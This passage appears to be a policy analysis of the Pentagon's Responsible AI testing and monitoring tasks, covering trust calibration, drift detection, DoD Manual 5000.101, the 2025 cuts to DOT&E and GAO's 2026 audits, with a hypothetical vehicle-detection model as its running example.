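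Under Task 2.2.1, components' Responsible AI leads must require vendors and developers to plan and pay for training and manuals before fielding. Users should learn what the capability does, what performance to expect, and what risks and harms it could bring. For the vehicle finder, a useful manual would give the detection rates for desert and snow on its first page. Razin and Alexander recommend starting with small or low-risk tasks and handing functions to the system one at a time, so that users can adjust their expectations. The weakness of this task is that the vendor describes its own product's failings. Independent test results could correct the vendor's account if they reach whoever writes the manual.

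People also vary widely in how they respond to AI, and one person's response changes over time. To address this, the test office suggests training users and restricting who may become one. This suggestion follows from the evidence. If a design works only for operators with unusually good judgment about it, the unit needs to select those operators or change the design.

Task 2.2.2 requires systems with human-facing interfaces to give traceable feedback on their status, and requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. More information on the screen won't necessarily help users calibrate their trust better. Razin and Alexander describe research in which users made a quick overall judgment about whether to trust the system instead of examining each explanation, so the mere appearance of transparency could reassure them. A plain warning such as "in snow, this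 model misses four trucks in ten" would probably help an analyst more than a heat map.

The Patriot crews had an off switch, but a switch helps only if someone notices the need to use it. When a person monitors a system for trouble, the test office wants testers to measure how late information reaches that person and whether they stay effective when overloaded, tired or bored.

Engineers can also automate part of the monitoring. In a design called runtime assurance, they pair the machine-learning model with a simpler, more dependable alternative, which may be a person, and a decision module chooses between the two in real time. The module may check whether the current input lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would change the model's answer. If so, it switches to the alternative. This can prevent the worst errors, but testers then have to show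 that the module recognizes when to switch, that it switches in time, and that the alternative can perform the task.

### One performance drop, from the camera to the retest

The remaining tasks deal with systems already in use. Task 2.2.3 calls for guidance that makes program offices responsible for monitoring performance after fielding and for setting up ways for operators to report changes in performance, unexpected behavior, and cases in which the system disengaged. Part (d) of task 2.1.2 requires tools that detect natural degradation and attacks, and that can notify testers or operators during an attack.

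Suppose a unit takes the vehicle finder from the desert to a snowy region. The first change is in the images, which software can compare with those used in training and testing. It can raise an alert when the two sets differ by more than an agreed amount. An analyst sees the alert, starts checking every image by hand and files a report. The program office confirms the problem, collects snowy images and retrains the model. Testers then check the retrained model in snow and repeat the desert tests, because retraining may have harmed its performance there.

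This process can fail at the first step if nobody records the images. Developers often use diagnostic instruments while building a system and remove them before fielding because they add weight and use power. The Department of Defense test office argues for keeping them in AI systems, whose behavior changes with every retraining. Contractors won't keep the instruments in for free, so the program has to require them in the contract and budget for them.

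Even a well-instrumented system can miss wrong answers, because comparing images directly detects only changes in the input. The comparison may raise an alarm over a harmless change in color, or raise none when an enemy starts using decoys that look just like the trucks in the training set. To measure accuracy in the field, someone has to establish what was really in the pictures.

Small drops in a system's performance take many checks to detect. Suppose analysts check its results on 20 pictures of trucks a day. If the detection rate falls from 95 to 60 percent, the average number of misses rises from one a day to eight, which they would notice almost at once. If it falls to 90 percent, the average rises only to two. By a standard approximation, an 80 percent chance of catching that smaller drop, with a 5 percent risk of reporting a drop when there is none, requires about 150 independent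 pictures, or more than a week of checking. Informal reports can't replace these checks, because analysts see the system's false alarms on their screens but not the trucks it misses.

An alert also needs a threshold and someone responsible for acting on it. The CDAO's framework recommends that testers and users set performance levels that trigger intervention. Analysts will learn to dismiss the warning if the level is too sensitive, and the unit may keep using the tool for days if the alert goes only to the contractor. An analyst who has lost patience with the software may also stop opening it, which protects that analyst's work but leaves the program office with no report and no data.

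The right response to a drop in performance also depends on its cause. Engineers can address errors caused by snow with more training data, but a painted pattern that hides trucks requires an investigation and a warning to other units. If engineers mistake an attack for ordinary drift, they may retrain the model on data the enemy has influenced. The requirement in 2.1.2(d) to detect both drift and attacks is sensible, though much harder to meet than a requirement for a general alarm.

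The last step is to retest the revised model, which the program can't do if it has already disbanded its test team. Depending on the change, the model and its data may need formal approval again, and an autonomous weapon may need recertification under DoD's weapons directive. The unit needs a rule for using the old version until the retest is complete.

### The incentive to raise trust

One objection to the tenet is that the Pathway's promise of faster adoption creates an incentive to raise trust instead of calibrating it. In task 1.1.3, the Department of Defense places the metrics for Responsible AI among its measures of "AI transformation". An office under pressure to field AI could treat higher trust as progress, and a confident demonstration or a friendlier interface might raise trust more easily than improving the system would.

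Contractors have the same incentive. Razin and Alexander write that vendors generally have an interest in maximizing trust, and they cite Tesla's large share of crashes involving automated driving as an example. The incentive is plausible even without this example, but the crash share is fairly weak evidence for it, since it also depends on how many such cars each company has on the road and how fully each company reports its crashes.

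DoD policy calls for "justified confidence" and "appropriate" trust. The 2025 guidebook treats both over-trust and under-trust as errors. Razin and Alexander go further and warn against designing systems to maximize trust.

The reply is a sound reading of the policy. Raising trust in a good system that soldiers ignore is also fine, since calibrating trust and speeding adoption both require more trust in that case. The two goals conflict when a system is worse than its users believe, which is also when the program office has the least reason to pay for an honest measurement.

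Task 2.1.2 asks for metrics of trustworthiness and confidence, but none of the ten tasks requires a program to report how closely its users' reliance matches the system's performance. A program could run a survey, find that trust had risen, and present the result as progress under the tenet. Readers couldn't tell the operator who got 84 decisions right from the more trusting one who got 80 unless the program also reported how many right and wrong recommendations its operators accepted.

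## What the Pentagon's test offices have done with the tasks

A program manager probably won't report how closely users' reliance matches a system's performance unless someone with authority over the program insists. The CDAO mostly lacks that authority. Its test frameworks are guidance, so programs don't have to follow them. OUSD(R&E) approves the developmental test strategies of certain large programs, but for the others it oversees, it can only advise the official who decides whether the program goes ahead.

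Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code, a major weapon program can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing under a plan DOT&E approved in advance. The office also keeps an oversight list, which includes smaller programs, and reviews the test plans of everything on it. An AI tool that isn't on the list gets operational testing only from its own service, if at all.

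### The manual for operational testers

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on December 9, 2024. It is DOT&E's main response to Tenet 2, particularly task 2.1.4, although it cites none of the tenet's task numbers. The manual covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests measure how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do. The manual's procedures apply across the department, whether or not a system is on the oversight list. For systems on the list, DOT&E reviews and approves any departure from the procedures.

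Many of the rules concern data. Developers train a model on one dataset and tune it on another. They share a third with the testers so that both sides score the model the same way. The manual adds an independent test set that shares no items with the other three and that the developers never see. It must include examples unlike the training data. For the vehicle finder, testers could hold back a few thousand snowy pictures so that the developers could not tune the model to pass on them. Program managers must also make sure testers can get the training data and the model's technical specifications.

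The rules on users are less consistent. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether they recognize and react to unexpected behavior. Those criteria are close to calibrated trust. But the same list includes "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", and the operator who accepted all 100 recommendations would score very well on that. The list doesn't require testers to compare users' reliance with the system's accuracy, so a test team could follow the manual exactly and still miss a mismatch between the two.

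The manual is stronger on what happens after fielding. Every test strategy must include a monitoring plan, and the program manager must set the criteria that trigger new tests. Testers must support automatic alerts, ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode, and timely detection of data drift. These provisions cover much of what task 2.2.3 calls for from program offices. Live-fire tests must include poisoned data and attempts to deceive the model, which partly makes up for the lack of a finished security guide under task 2.1.7.

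The manual's largest omission is generative AI, which it excludes, along with reinforcement learning, until test procedures for them mature. It still includes guidance for test planners to account for "hallucinations", or false or nonsensical generated content. The exclusion matters more now than it did in 2024. The military uses GAO examined for its October 2026 audit include agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision and usually relies on a generative model.

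The manual also sets no pass marks. Each program must demonstrate that its system conforms to the five ethical principles, and the manual refers readers to the CDAO's Responsible AI toolkit for specifics. The CDAO and the programs therefore still have to do the hard part of task 2.1.1, which is turning the principles into testable claims.

The manual still appears to be in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, lists the manual's parent instruction under its original date of December 9, 2024, and shows no replacement. This evidence is indirect, but a new instruction would probably have led to a new manual too.

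### Fewer overseers and a shorter list

DOT&E, the office that wrote the manual, lost most of its staff less than six months after the manual took effect. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" and cut its civilian workforce. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026) gives the number of authorized civilian posts, including administrative ones, before and after the cut.

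| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press accounts give a higher starting number. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office had 126 authorized posts before the order, 106 of them filled. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, also give 126 in a letter to Hegseth, citing GAO's briefing slides (released by Senator Warren's office, 2026). The table's number may be lower because it leaves out units that the order abolished. All the accounts give 30 posts after the order, so the cut was between 66 and 76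 percent, depending on the starting number.

One of the two directorates that DOT&E closed handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Judging by its name, that directorate probably handled much of the office's work on AI policy. DOT&E has since built up its cyber and space staff faster than its staff in most other areas.

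The oversight list also shrank in fiscal 2025, from 265 programs to 173, after holding between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to 2024. The staff cuts don't account for the whole drop, since some programs had finished testing and others had merged or ended. DOT&E removed others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Those removals are the worrying ones, because an understaffed office has a reason to decide that. Even with the shorter list and the partial recovery in staff, the workload rose from about three programs per post before the order to almost four in January 2026, by the table's count.

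The officers who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. The order also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages DOT&E's test data, and officers had trouble accessing the data for about two months. They said the cuts raise the risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The officers aren't neutral witnesses, because their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but they know their own workload best, and the staffing figures support their account. Military Times points out that GAO found a risk but did not confirm any case of a fielded system with an undetected fault.

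DOT&E's coverage is thinnest for fast-track programs. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets a program skip many of the usual steps to prototype or field something quickly. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs. The Warren and Norcross letter quotes GAO slides showing that 15 of roughly 110 were on the oversight list as of February 2026. DOT&E's officers worry that the services could choose the fast track to avoid operational testing. GAO's tables cover weapons of every kind and do not list AI separately, but managers who expect to retrain an AI program's model every few weeks have an obvious reason to prefer the fast track, even if they don't want to avoid testers.

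The public can now see less of what testing remains. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website. It had removed the annual reports by July 31, according to the letter. The law quoted in the letter requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, which differs from publishing one online. POGO, a watchdog group, has archived the reports and oversight lists.

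### The Pentagon's reasons for the cuts

Hegseth wrote in his memo that he was making the cuts because an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in DOT&E that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

The complaint about duplication has some merit. A program may have to satisfy its service's operational test agency, the developmental testers and DOT&E, and GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. In a separate December 2025 audit, GAO also found that DoD's test policies for the two acquisition pathways that receive most of the weapons budget largely failed to reflect good practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds.

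The size of the cut is harder to defend. The operational testing account was $348.7 million in fiscal 2025, so if the savings came from that account, Hegseth was treating about 86 percent of it as unnecessary. Involving testers early also takes more of their time, because they work on each program for longer. The department has been slow to explain its reasoning. Congress wanted a report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of passing its 2026 appropriations act, but DOT&E had not submitted it as of May 2026. In June, a year after the order, the office was still analyzing its own workforce and workload.

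### GAO's audit of Responsible AI

GAO's other 2026 report covers the CDAO's part of the work. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked GAO to review how DoD was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance, and the auditors worked on it from September 2024 to October 2026. They interviewed officials, examined the CDAO's records and surveyed ten components about one AI use each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

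The CDAO's records showed 29 of the Pathway's 64 tasks incomplete in April 2026, which leaves 55 percent finished. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's goals of 56 percent by fiscal 2024, 76 percent by fiscal 2025 and 84 percent by fiscal 2026. On that schedule the Pathway was about two years behind. The count covers all six tenets, so it doesn't show how many of the ten tasks under Tenet 2 are done. It also counts a published memo the same as a working test range. The CDAO had no metrics for whether Responsible AI was being put into practice in the systems themselves.

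A shortage of staff helps explain the delay. A 2023 memo authorized the ten posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, but seven were vacant, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill them while the CDAO was restructuring. That left only three people to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers to its adoption.

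The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are meant to resolve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components had problems in those months that they thought the council could have helped with. One of them, the Air Force, was building its own oversight structure and had difficulty learning what others had done. The council has resumed meeting, but as of the audit it still had no charter setting its duties or how often it meets.

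EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey answers most relevant to Tenet 2. Four of the ten components reported that no requirements for their chosen system matched the Responsible AI tenets. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified operational risks, and nine had at least begun to set up oversight bodies.

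GAO cautions against treating the ten hand-picked cases as representative of the 378 uses that DoD has reported. A "don't know" may mean only that the person who filled in the form didn't run the system. The components also answered between June and August 2025, mostly during the council's long break and before the strategy of January 2026, so their answers don't reflect any changes that strategy made. Even so, real-time monitoring is in the first sentence of the tenet. If three of ten components could not say, three years later, whether a system they had chosen to describe would get it, the instruction had not reached everyone who needed it.

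Some of the written answers describe practical obstacles that a policy office could fix. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks. The Air Force said that contractors' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. The manual tries to solve this access problem through contracts.

GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. DoD agreed to both by email, though its agreement on staffing is hard to reconcile with what CDAO officials had told the auditors about the vacancies. In an earlier audit, GAO had also recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. DoD partly agreed, sent a plan in August 2024 and had provided nothing further by September 2025. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department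 to carry out the earlier recommendations.

### A new chain of command and a new definition

The restructuring that held up the CDAO's hiring began on August 14, 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Until then the CDAO had reported to the Deputy Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Feinberg said he wanted to speed delivery by bringing AI research, engineering and deployment closer together. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the CDAO's predecessor, objected that such a move signals to the force that AI is not a priority.

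The move should make it easier to build the shared testing tools and ranges that tasks 2.1.2 and 2.1.3 call for, because the CDAO is now in the same organization as the developmental test office and the Test Resource Management Center. But one Under Secretary, whose job is to deliver technology, can now settle disputes between those who want to field a system and those who want to test it further. DOT&E could still object from outside, but it was losing its staff that same summer.

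According to GAO, the January 2026 strategy changed the meaning of Responsible AI to using models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military applications. A usage policy is a supplier's rule about what customers may do with its product, such as a ban on using it to choose targets. The strategy also makes a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it.

A definition like this settles whether the department is free to use a model, but Tenet 2 is about whether a soldier should rely on it. A vehicle finder with no restrictions on its use could still miss four trucks in ten in snow. The two ideas are compatible, but an official who has to show progress on Responsible AI can now point to the terms of a license, which are much easier to produce than test results.

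The December 2024 manual also conflicts directly with Hegseth's definition over the ethical principles. It requires programs to demonstrate alignment with all five, including "equitable", which his definition leaves out. A test team that follows the manual therefore has to collect evidence its leadership no longer asks for. But the strategy directs the department to measure what new AI capabilities do for the mission. That is the purpose of operational testing, so a test office could use the order to argue for more of it.

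Soldiers will now notice more or less of Tenet 2 depending on how the department buys the system. If the vehicle finder is part of a major aircraft program, the law still requires an operational test under a plan that DOT&E has approved, and the manual adds independent data and a monitoring plan. If a service buys the same software as a fast-track prototype, the manual still applies, but there is a good chance nobody at DOT&E is checking. The manual does not cover a chatbot that summarizes intelligence reports, and the chatbot's users depend on guidance that the program may ignore.

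### Speed and independent testing

Hegseth argued for speed in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The reasoning is that troops who wait for a perfect system go without one in the meantime, which is also dangerous. An analyst with no vehicle finder may miss more trucks than one whose tool works badly in snow. Engineers can also fix software after delivery, unlike a tank.

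Warren and Norcross respond that Congress created DOT&E after scandals over failed weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The risks taken in buying these weapons passed to the people who had to use the M16, and would have passed to those using the Sergeant York. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts at DOT&E "reckless and damaging".

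Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a flawed system reaches its users. Early fielding may well be the safer choice if the unit finds the flaw within days and the program fixes it within weeks, at least for a tool that only advises an analyst. But if nobody records the pictures or checks the answers, the flaw stays and the analysts go on trusting the tool. The argument for speed therefore depends on the monitoring, user feedback and retesting that Tenet 2 calls for, where DoD can show the least progress. That argument is weaker still for a weapon that can kill the wrong people on its first day in service.

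No failure has been confirmed since the cuts, but this is weak evidence for either side, because a smaller staff would likely document fewer shortfalls whether or not the weapons had become worse.

Congress has asked for more independent testing but has not yet secured it. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties, but the next request cut the operational testing account by about two-thirds. GAO has asked whether the law should explicitly put fast-track programs under DOT&E's oversight. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare, which is likely to increase the demand for testing.
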